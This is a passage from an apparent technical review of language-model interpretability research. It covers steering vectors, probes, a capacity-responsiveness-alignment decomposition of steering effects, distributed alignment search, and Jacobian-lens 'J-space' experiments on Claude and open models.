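When asked for JSON, this model always wraps it in markdown code fences (rows of three backticks) unless the prompt forbids it. Galeone and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the unembedding vector of the fence from that of the opening brace, which starts an unfenced answer. The activation's dot product with this direction separates unfenced from fenced answers. Adding the direction in layers 20 to 25 of the model's 26 removed every fence and left the JSON valid and the answers correct. None of 100 random directions of the same length had this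 effect.

The second behaviour is making up answers about things that don't exist. Asked for the capital of Norlandia, an invented country, the model usually supplies one instead of declining to answer. Galeone and colleagues compared 50 such questions with 50 about real things. A linear probe had an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward, meaning it ranked every invented entity above every real one. The mean difference also separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model decline less often. A sparse autoencoder feature that was active for 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones had no effect on how often the model declined, even at 50 times its strength.

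They then measured the angle between a detecting direction and a refusing direction, both built from unembedding vectors. The detecting direction is the average vector for cautious first words, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average for confident ones, such as "Paris". The refusing direction is the average for words such as "cannot" minus the average for words such as "Yes". The cosine between them was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. The cosine between the mean difference and the refusing direction was −0.06. Two unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude.

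The detecting direction in this pair also controls refusals to some extent, so its 83-degree angle to the refusing direction is only weak evidence of a gap between detection and control. Adding the detecting direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40% and caused no refusals on real questions. In a small test on 20 invented entities, adding it raised refusals from 60% to 85%, while adding the part of the refusing direction perpendicular to it raised them to 80%. The mean difference is a clearer example of detection without control.

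Galeone and colleagues also rotated the detecting direction 15 degrees towards the refusing one. On a harder set of questions, using the rotated vector raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented entities and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. But they compared the rotated vector only with no intervention, so the rotation itself may have contributed little.

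### Why the angle does not predict steerability

Galeone and colleagues tested and rejected the idea that the angle between a detector and a controlling direction predicts whether a behaviour is steerable. The angle for code fences was zero only because they had used the same vector as both detector and controlling direction. For code fences too, the mean difference is nearly perpendicular to the direction that removes them. There is also no single detecting direction to measure from, since their two perfect detectors of invented entities had a cosine of 0.11 with each other.

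The angle also did not correspond to differences in behaviour across models. The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models that responded differently to questions about invented entities. Llama 3.2 1B declined every question, Qwen 2.5 1.5B declined 40%, and the two Gemma models mostly made up answers. The two behaviours did differ in how well the controlling direction worked as a detector. Its AUC was close to 1 for code fences but only about 0.7 for invented entities. However, this test requires a direction already known to control the behaviour.

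Galeone and colleagues regard the similar cosines as a real regularity because the models have different vocabularies. A simpler explanation may be that the word lists behind the two directions overlap. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while one adds "It" and the other subtracts it. If all token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11.

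A comparison by Sadeghi and Becker gives firmer evidence that different directions work best for detection and control. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, they tested a continuous range of directions from a linear discriminant, which suits detection, to the mean difference. They set the strength of each direction so that it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, which prevented any direction from steering better just because it was applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

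For sentiment, a direction partway along the range steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for detection and steering matched. Sadeghi and Becker also carried directions from one model to another with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance. The mean difference kept less of its effect than the probe did in 11 of 12 pairs of models, but nine of the pairs were inconclusive by criteria set in advance.

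### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The angle between two vectors does not account for the layers that turn an activation into an output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) includes these layers by calculating how a small change to one activation affects the probability of a concept's words.

Let p be the vector of the model's next-token probabilities, where p_y is the probability of token y. Let m be a vector with a 1 for every token on the concept's word list and a 0 for every other token. The model's expression of the concept is m · p, the total probability of the listed tokens.

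Now someone adds a small vector v to the activation x. This changes the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, by approximately

u = Jv

where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to x. Each entry of J is the rate at which one token's logit changes with one number in x, so J stands in for all the remaining layers, but only near this particular activation.

Raising every logit equally has no effect, since the probabilities must still sum to one. A token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average:

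Δp_y ≈ p_y (u_y − ū), with ū = Σ p_y u_y

Adding this up over the listed tokens gives the change in the concept's expression:

Δ(m · p) ≈ Σ m_y p_y (u_y − ū) = Cov_p(m, u)

Cov_p is the covariance over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. A covariance always equals the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

Δ(m · p) ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(m) × Corr_p(m, Jv)

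The first factor, σ_p(Jv), is the capacity of v. It measures how much v shifts the logits relative to one another, whichever words gain.

The second, σ_p(m), is the concept's responsiveness, which does not depend on v. If P is the total probability of the listed words, responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)). It is highest, at 0.5, when P is 50%, and falls to about 0.1 when P is 1% or 99%. A concept is therefore hard to promote if the model is very unlikely to express it, or if the model is already so likely to express it that its probability can barely rise.

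Corr_p(m, Jv) is the alignment, between −1 and 1. It is high if the logits that rise most are those of the listed words.

Shafran and Geva illustrate the factors with the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 80% and "green" and "red" 10% each (these numbers are invented), and the word list contains only "green". The table shows three vectors that each raise the logit of "green" by 1.

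| Change in the logits of green, blue, red | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in the probability of "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | +0.09 |
| +1, +1, 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.11 | +0.01 |
| +1, +2, 0 | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.36 | −0.07 |

The third vector has the most capacity, yet it makes "green" less likely, because "blue" gains more.

Shafran and Geva added a mean-difference vector for green at different tokens of the prompt and calculated its effect on the word that follows the prompt. Responsiveness was the same at every token because the predicted word was the same. Alignment was only 0.14 at the last token but 0.88 at the word "green", seven tokens earlier. The effect at "green" was 3.2 times as large. Since the alignment there was 6.3 times as high, the capacity must have been about half that of the last token. Choosing the more sensitive of these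 two positions would therefore have meant choosing the one where the vector had less effect.

### What happens when one factor is low

Shafran and Geva tested the formula on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, with 50 concepts such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. For each concept, GPT-4.1 mini completed 304 sentence openings in a way that expressed the concept, and it also completed every opening once in an ordinary way. The steering vector is the mean difference between the two kinds of sentences.

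They then took 16,000 passages of web text, added the vector at one of the last eight tokens, and measured how much more likely the concept's words became at the end of the passage. For each factor, they compared the top quarter of cases with the bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the vector suppress the concept instead. When all three were low, the vector had essentially no effect.

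Part of this result follows from mathematics, because the formula must hold for a small enough vector, and a low factor must then produce a small effect. The experiment also shows that the pattern holds for vectors of a realistic size, and that cases with exactly one low factor are common (26 to 31% of those classified). The two percentages depend partly on how much each factor varies, so they don't show that responsiveness matters more than capacity.

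Testing each factor separately is more informative. For capacity, let F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, the matrix that converts small changes in the logits into changes in probability, and let G = JᵀFJ. The capacity of v is √(vᵀGv), and the output is most sensitive to the eigenvectors of G with large eigenvalues λᵢ. The effective number of such directions is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which equals k if k directions matter equally and the others don't matter at all. Its median was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. It was only 8 to 13 in early layers, and the directions vary between contexts.

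Most changes to an activation have little effect on the output. Mean-difference vectors had 90% more capacity than random directions of the same length, while linear probe weights had 38% more.

To study responsiveness, Shafran and Geva measured which tokens gained probability when they applied a vector weakly enough to keep the text fluent. About 94.5% of the gain went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%, and random vectors produced the same pattern. However, 2.5% of Gemma's vocabulary is about 6,400 tokens, most of which are unlikely at any given point, so the result is less striking than it sounds.

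An experiment by Sadeghi and Becker is perhaps better evidence. They steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions, using steering strengths that had a small side effect on neutral text. This increased the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points where a model had been giving various wrong answers, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had kept repeating the same wrong answer. The formula predicts this difference if "I don't know" had a very low probability in the second group, though they did not measure the three factors.

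Alignment depends heavily on the context. At any activation one can calculate the direction with the best alignment,

v* ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹ JᵀFm

where JᵀFm is the gradient of the concept's expression and λ is now a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. (If we ignore the final normalisation, G at the last layer is Cov(γ | x), and the formula becomes the dual steering of Park and colleagues, with this gradient in place of a probe's weights.) For the same concept in two different contexts, the best directions were almost perpendicular in early layers. In most of the models their cosine stayed below 0.2 even in late ones. A direction taken from one context and applied in another had less than 10% of the best possible alignment in early layers and at most 40% later.

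One fixed vector per concept can thus be right only on average. Other researchers have found that steering with such a vector works better on some prompts than on others, and that this variation is partly predictable. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a classifier that uses activations from the first few generated tokens to predict the result of steering. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.80 for concepts seen in training and 0.72 for new ones.

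The formula can also help decide where to steer. When Shafran and Geva added a vector only at the quarter of positions with the highest predicted effect, the steering score was on average 44% higher than when they added it at the same number of random positions. Adding it at the positions with the lowest predicted effect gave a score 15.5% lower than random positions did.

### Causal probes

An ordinary probe can use any direction that separates its training examples, including directions that the later layers hardly respond to. Shafran and Geva exclude most of those directions by averaging G over the training sentences, taking into account the next token and up to seven later ones, and keeping only the 128 eigenvectors of the average with the largest eigenvalues. They then train a linear probe, after every training step projecting its weights back into the space these eigenvectors span,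 and call the result a causal probe.

Causal probes steered better than ordinary ones in all four models. The median improvement was 118% on Gemma, 57% on Qwen, 23% on Mistral and 17% on Llama, with the largest gains in early and middle layers. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% with ordinary probes to 90.4% with causal ones. An ordinary probe's weights must therefore include components that help slightly with detection but contribute little to steering.

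These gains often brought the probes only to about the level of the mean difference, which is much simpler to compute. The restriction also addresses only one of the three factors, capacity. G measures sensitivity to changes in any words, so confining a probe to G's main directions doesn't guarantee alignment. Because G varies with the context, its average is a compromise, as in other methods that average Jacobians. "Causal" in the name means that the directions can be used to change the output, and doesn't imply that the network itself uses them.

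### The limits of small steps and word lists

The formula uses the values of J and p before the edit, but a large edit changes both. In the first row of the table above, the formula predicts that "green" gains 0.09, but the exact gain from raising its logit by 1 is 0.13. This error comes only from converting logits into probabilities. In a real network, the later layers can also respond nonlinearly, and steering vectors are often large.

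The word lists are crude. Each list includes every token that occurs in the training sentences expressing the concept and never in the ordinary ones, so a single accidental occurrence can put a token on the list, and every listed token counts equally. Like Arad and colleagues' output score, the lists are weak for concepts that have no vocabulary of their own, such as deception. The improvement from causal probes doesn't depend on the lists, because it was measured by having a language model judge whether the text expressed the concept.

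All four models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and there is some evidence that a model's size affects whether an intervention works. Galeone and colleagues found the same cosine in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, but the intervention that worked on the 2B model did not work on the 9B model.

### Predicting steerability with the logit lens

Calculating J requires passing derivatives through the rest of the network for every activation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a diagnostic that takes less computation, the linear accessibility profile. Its main component, A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens at a given layer already ranks the correct next token first. A second component measures how much this accuracy improves if a small trained network first corrects the activation, and a third measures how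 strongly the output reacts to small random changes.

Billa built 25 families of prompts with two possible one-word answers each, such as "Europe" or "Asia", and tested steering on 24 of them. The steering vector was the mean difference between the two answers, and Billa measured its effect as the rise in the target answer's probability. On five models with up to 8 billion parameters, families with a higher peak A_lin were easier to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

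Families for which both numbers are almost zero inflate these correlations. Among families with a peak A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 on Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, though it remained between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three models. A_lin was also low on prompts that Gemma 2 2B answered wrongly, never exceeding 0.17 in any of five broader groups of tasks. It may therefore partly reflect whether the model can do the task at all.

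The A_lin diagnostic was much more useful than probe accuracy for choosing a layer. A trained probe identified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, while steering at the layer with the highest A_lin raised it by 0.350. In another test, a vector from London to Paris had no effect at the middle layer, a common default. At layer 22, the same vector made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

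Billa agrees with Shafran and Geva that a steering vector has to make the right words more likely in the output, and that separating groups of activations well does not ensure this. Billa explains the success of A_lin by applying the final output map directly to the steering vector and checking whether the target token ranks first. This check roughly computes u = Jv without the remaining layers, so it approximates alignment best near the end of the network. It also explains one of A_lin's failures, the direction for even and odd numbers, which hardly steered the output despite a moderate A_lin of 0.27. The output map ranked that direction's target token about 13,000th.

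The other failure is harder to explain. For "he" and "she", Billa reports an A_lin of 0.50 but a gain of only 0.012, and suggests that "she" had little room to improve because its probability was already about 0.4. But responsiveness at a probability of 0.4 is 0.49, almost the maximum. If Shafran and Geva are right, the small gain must be due to low capacity or low alignment. The failure may also be less clear, since an appendix to Billa's paper lists a gain of 0.151 for this family on Gemma 2 2B.

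A larger disagreement is about the earlier layers. Billa found that A_lin was zero for roughly the first three quarters of a network and concluded that adding a mean difference there will not work. But a direction that the logit lens cannot read may still affect the output after later layers transform it, and J accounts for those later layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reported tasks where this happened. Billa's experiment also favoured late layers in ways that Shafran and Geva's did not. Billa added each vector at its original size and scored the next word, while Shafran and Geva tried 14 strengths and judged up to 50 tokens of text.

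A_lin is probably best used as a quick check of whether steering towards a one-word answer is worth trying, and at which layer. It gives one number per concept and layer that doesn't depend on the steering vector, so it can't distinguish a good vector from a bad one.

### Vectors that drive a task in only one format

The mean difference for invented entities detected a concept without controlling the behaviour. Conversely, in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found vectors that control a task but don't represent its concept in the same way across formats.

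Opiełka and colleagues studied seven relations, such as antonyms, which a model has to infer from examples like "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". The examples came as open questions in English, open questions in another language, or multiple-choice questions. An attention block consists of many heads that work in parallel, each with its own output. The researchers selected heads in two ways.

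The first method selects heads by their causal effect. The experimenters scrambled a prompt so that it no longer showed the relation ("house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?"). They then replaced one head's output with its average on intact prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer, "dirty", became. The sum of the most effective heads' outputs is called a function vector. The second method selects heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a relation, even if the prompts have different formats. The sum of these heads' outputs is called a concept vector.

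The top five attention heads selected for function vectors and the top five selected for concept vectors did not overlap in any of the four models, which ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, while concept vectors were much more alike across formats.

Opiełka and colleagues compared them as steering vectors on prompts that mix English antonyms with French translations. Given the word "salty" in such a prompt, Llama 3.1 70B normally starts to write the French translation and gives the antonym "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, after the researchers added an antonym vector from each format.

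| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", and an opening bracket begins a multiple-choice answer. The function vectors carried the format of their examples as well as the relation. A researcher who tested the antonym vector only in the matching format would find it strong and might not suspect that it also carried the format.

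The evidence that the models use these heads is stronger for the function vectors. Even when the experimenters moved head outputs from one format into another, the most effective heads overlapped with those behind the function vectors and never with the top five behind the concept vectors. The concept vectors can change the output, as the table shows, but only under certain conditions. They had almost no effect on prompts without examples, where function vectors can make the model perform the task. Responsiveness cannot explain that difference, because it depends on the prompt and not on the vector, so the concept vectors must have less capacity or poorer alignment on those prompts.

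It is unclear why a model would form a general representation of "antonym" but not rely on it to find antonyms. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads may recognise the relation while other heads carry it out, or that they may be a backup. Their method selected heads that each represent all seven relations, so it could have missed heads that represent a single relation in every format and drive the answer.

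## Bases chosen for their effect on the output

Researchers derived most of the vectors described so far from activations alone and learned their effect on the output afterwards. Two other methods use the output to choose the basis. Distributed alignment search tests a specific hypothesis about how a network solves a task. The Jacobian lens gives a vector for every token in the vocabulary without needing such a hypothesis.

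### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search. The method starts from a causal model, a small algorithm with named intermediate variables that might describe how the network works. In the basic experiment, called an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a "base" input, replaces part of an activation with its value on a different "source" input, and then runs the later layers. The researcher also makes the matching replacement to a variable in the algorithm. If that part of the activation plays the variable's role, the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

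One of the paper's examples is a tiny network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, and outputs true if both are true. The network has two hidden numbers, which are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs true if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose p is false and q is true in the base input, and both are true in the source. If the algorithm takes p from the source, its answer changes to true.

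| Run | Hidden numbers | Output score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20 | false |
| Source input | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |
| Base with h₁ from the source | (0.60, 0.94) | −0.26 | false |
| Base with the rotated coordinate for p from the source | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |

Replacing h₁ fails because h₁ mixes p and q. Rotating the hidden numbers back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates equal to p and q. Replacing the p coordinate and then undoing this rotation gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

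In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so distributed alignment search learns it by gradient descent while the network's own weights stay fixed. In its simplest form it adjusts a matrix R, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, until the edit

x′ = x_base + R Rᵀ(x_source − x_base)

makes the network's output match the algorithm's. Rᵀ is the encoder and R is the decoder. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the replacement.

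This accuracy needs a baseline. In the example, the rotated coordinate for p agrees with the algorithm on all 16 pairs of inputs, but h₁, the wrong choice, agrees on 15, and always answering "false" would agree on 12.

Using the same R for reading and writing also limits which concepts the method can separate. In the earlier two-number example, the two concepts had writing directions 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can swap concept 1 alone. Either the edit disturbs concept 2, or the amount it transfers depends partly on concept 2.

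Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two and the last two both match or both differ. For example, (A, A, B, B) is true and (A, B, C, C) is false. An algorithm that first works out whether each pair is equal fitted the network's first layer with 100% accuracy in the best setting. When the method used whole neurons instead of rotated directions, the best result was 73%, compared with 50% for chance. An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near chance.

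A second test shows that a subspace can score perfectly under the wrong label. BERT was fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence still follows when one word changes, such as "taxi" to "car". A subspace at layer 9 scored 100% as the variable for whether the first word implies the second. But Geiger and colleagues then applied a further rotation within that subspace and split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. Replacing both words also replaces the relation between them, so the original test could not show whether the network had already computed the relation.

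The search found nothing in small untrained networks. In very wide ones, it raised the accuracy above chance, because a large enough space contains some random structure that has the desired effect on the output.

### How Llama finds the month six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses distributed alignment search to determine how Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August". Probes alone would probably have led to the wrong answer, because language models represent the months in a circle, which suggests that the model moves six steps around it.

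Feucht and colleagues looked for subspaces at the last token of the question that hold the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. If the starting-month subspace is right, copying its contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December". Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time for both the starting month and the number to add. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the resulting month began to work almost every time. The model therefore seems to combine the starting month and the number to add in that block.

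Probes found the circle of months at the token for the starting month, but at the last token they found it reliably only from layers 22 to 25, after the addition. At layer 18, the model seems to use ordinary numbers instead. When the researchers took the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" and put it into a question about months, Llama answered "February", which is month 14 if the count continues past December. These swaps worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. In the other direction, the activation from "six months after August" made Llama complete an addition problem with 14 (or, oddly, 114) and never with a month. Counting answers like 114, Llama gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases.

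The same swaps can locate a mistake. For questions that Llama gets wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the swaps produced the correct sum (30 in this case) 63% of the time. Llama had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

This required a good guess about the algorithm and a separate search for each variable and layer, so it would be hard to repeat for every concept in a model.

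### A vector for every token

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the directions that make a model likely to say a given word, either immediately or later in the text. The Jacobian that Shafran and Geva used describes one activation in one context. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, average over many contexts. For each layer they compute

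J̄ = average of ∂x_final(t′) / ∂x(t)

Here x(t) is the activation at position t in that layer, and x_final(t′) is the activation after the last layer at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The matrix J̄ then stands in for all the remaining layers. Apart from a normalisation step, the score of token y is

γ(y) · J̄x = v_y · x, where v_y = J̄ᵀγ(y)

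The vector v_y is the token's vector in that layer. If J̄ is the identity matrix, this becomes the logit lens.

On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings were mostly noise in the first third of the layers and gave the next token in the last few. In between, they often showed something the model had computed but not output. For a sentence asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the top tokens included "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

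Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses and found that the best one for predicting the model's output was not the best one for changing it. The tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next token in every layer, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. But on prompts with a known hidden step, the Jacobian lens was the best at finding that step, while the tuned lens tended to give the final answer instead. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's vector for the hidden step changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the vector that either of the other lenses gave for that step.

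There are more tokens than dimensions, so an activation x can be written exactly as a weighted sum of token vectors in infinitely many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients, and search for the combination closest to x. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space. The closest combination is the part of x inside the J-space, and the remainder is the part outside. The inside part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

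### Swapping two concepts

To replace a concept s with a concept t, Gurnee and colleagues put the two token vectors side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t]. The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amounts c = V⁺x of the two vectors that best reproduce x. They then exchange the two amounts:

x′ = x + V(c_swapped − c)

This simplifies to x′ = x + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s). Suppose v_spider is (1, 0, 0), v_ant is (1, 1, 0), and the activation is (5, 1, 7). The activation contains 4 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", so the swap adds 3 × (0, 1, 0) and produces (5, 4, 7). The component perpendicular to both vectors, here the 7, stays the same.

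The swap writes with the same vectors that the lens reads with, so only experiments can show whether it works.

In one experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. It chose soccer, but when researchers replaced the vector for soccer with the one for "Rugby", it said "Rugby". Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that if the J-space only recorded a decision made elsewhere, editing it would have changed nothing. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the vector for "Rugby" is by definition one that promotes the word "Rugby", so adding it could change the answer even if the model had stored its choice outside the J-space.

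### Which part of a concept's vector has the effect

A more careful test uses concept vectors obtained without the lens. For each concept, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a combination of 16 token vectors and a remainder, then repeated the experiment that prompts the model to think of something and name it. They counted a swap as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

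| What the swap used | Share of the concept vector's variance | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| The token vectors themselves | – | 88% |
| The part inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| The part outside | about 93% | 5% |
| The part outside, with the lens coordinates held fixed | about 93% | 0% |

A component's size in the activations is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output. However, all the edits had the same length, whereas in the original concept vector the part inside the J-space is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The experiment therefore made the J-space part about four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it naturally is.

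The difference between 59% and 5% also follows partly from how the split works. If the concept's own token vector v_y is one of the 16 and the fit is exact, the remainder r is perpendicular to v_y, so v_y · r = 0. This product is the lens's estimate of how much r raises the score of the word y. The split therefore assigns nearly all of the average, direct tendency to say the word to the inside part before the experiment begins. This made a large difference likely, though not certain, because a network is not linear.

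Holding the lens coordinates fixed, by resetting them in every layer to their values without the edit, removed even the remainder's 5%. This suggests that the remainder works by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. But the procedure also keeps the old concept there at its usual strength, so the remainder may have a direct effect that the old concept outweighed.

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues raise a related objection in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. Gurnee and colleagues found that the feed-forward blocks amplify token vectors about ten times as much as random directions in the middle layers, and took this as a sign that the network broadcasts the J-space's contents widely. Butlin and colleagues reply that we should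 expect a method that selects vectors for their influence on later tokens to find influential vectors, even if those vectors all work in different ways. They don't consider the finding trivial, since nobody could have predicted the full range of effects.

### Steps the model never says

The objection is weaker when the edited word is not the answer. After the swap from "spider" to "ant", the model said the animal has 6 legs instead of 8. The vector for "ant" promotes the word "ant", but nothing in the definition of the lens implies that it should also promote "6". On 50 such two-step questions, swapping in a random replacement from the same category produced the answer that fits the replacement 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

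The vector for "spider" might still contain a little of the vector for "8", the answer. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers in which each kind of swap worked. Swaps of the hidden step worked earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If they worked only through a trace of the answer, both kinds should have worked at the same depth.

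They also repeated the split on 90 two-step questions, using vectors for the hidden step that they had computed without the lens. The part inside the J-space held 10 to 15% of the variance and changed the answer 61% of the time. The part outside changed it 28% of the time, or 6% with the lens coordinates held fixed. The J-space part had more effect, but 28% is still substantial. The earlier caveat about holding the old concept in place also applies here.

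A single swap can change the model's answers to many kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the model ranked the expected answer first 76 times, and 101 times when the edit was twice as strong. Failures were more common when the activation had contained little of the original token vector. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, possibly because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that don't match the number tokens.

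The best reply to the charge of circularity may be an experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe in their review. These neuroscientists helped develop the "global workspace" theory of the brain that inspired the paper's title, and their questions prompted some of its tests. Claude read a passage that implied a concept without naming it, such as France through a trip with croissants and the Louvre. It then had to either name the concept or deliberately name something else of the same kind. Removing the "France" vector in the early part of the middle layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but Claude said the word about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it. If the vector only promoted its own word, removing it would have made this mistake less common. In later layers, removing the vector did simply make the word less likely.

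### What continues when the J-space changes

Changing the J-space affects some tasks but not others, which suggests that it doesn't hold everything the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the tokens of the instruction. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

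"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, including the two that the swap did not affect. The experimenters did not edit the activations of the passage itself, and the model may have used those to identify the language when it continued the text. But it could have used the same activations when it had to name the language, and in that task its answer changed to match the swap.

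A second experiment avoids this complication by applying the swap at every position. The model had to continue text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters a line holds. It broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Numbers appeared even more often when the model had to give only the first letter of the count, and the swap changed "F" to "S". So the model used the count to break lines without putting it in the J-space.

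Gurnee and colleagues then weakened the J-space as a whole. At every token, over a range of layers, they removed the ten most active token vectors, except those for words the model was about to output. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance barely fell on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding an answer in a passage. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, perhaps because the written steps replaced some of what it would otherwise have needed to keep in the J-space.

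The procedure removed ten token vectors, but about 25 are typically active at once, so Anthropic's description of it as "deleting the J-space entirely" is too strong. A task that survives the procedure may still depend on the J-space. It is also hard to predict which tasks will survive. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among them, but performance fell on open trivia questions and not on multiple-choice questions about facts. Gurnee and colleagues call the surviving tasks "automatic", and suggest that the word could even be defined as independence from the J-space. Under that definition, the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space would be true but uninformative. The experiments on Spanish and on line breaks are better evidence, because they compare different uses of the same information.

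### Tests on other models

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports reproducing the paper's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling, and expects the lens to have limited but real practical uses, such as generating hypotheses about why a model behaved strangely.

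In GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, the logit lens was better than the Jacobian lens at identifying the model's next token in all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, it was better in 22 of 23. Fitting the Jacobian lens on more text did not help. These results alone are unsurprising, because the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting Claude's next token. But on GPT-2 it was also worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which is closer to its intended use.

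The GPT-2 test included no search for hidden steps and no swaps, so it does not undermine the main results on Claude. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The test is still a reason not to assume that the method works on very small models, which may have little unspoken reasoning to find.

The basis also depends on how the derivatives are computed. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* is a public collection of lenses for eight open models, the largest with about 280 billion parameters. It pairs each Jacobian lens with an "R-lens", which uses the same average but treats some of the network's nonlinear factors, such as the one that rescales activations, as constants during differentiation. The two lenses have different token vectors, but the network's activations and outputs are the same for both. The R-lens gives cleaner readings in early layers.

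Gurnee and colleagues did not know whether the J-space is almost empty in the first third of the network or whether their lens fails there. The cleaner readings from the R-lens suggest that at least some of the noise comes from the method, but they don't show that the R-lens vectors would also make better edits. Testing that would require the same swap experiments.

### How content outside the J-space can drive behaviour

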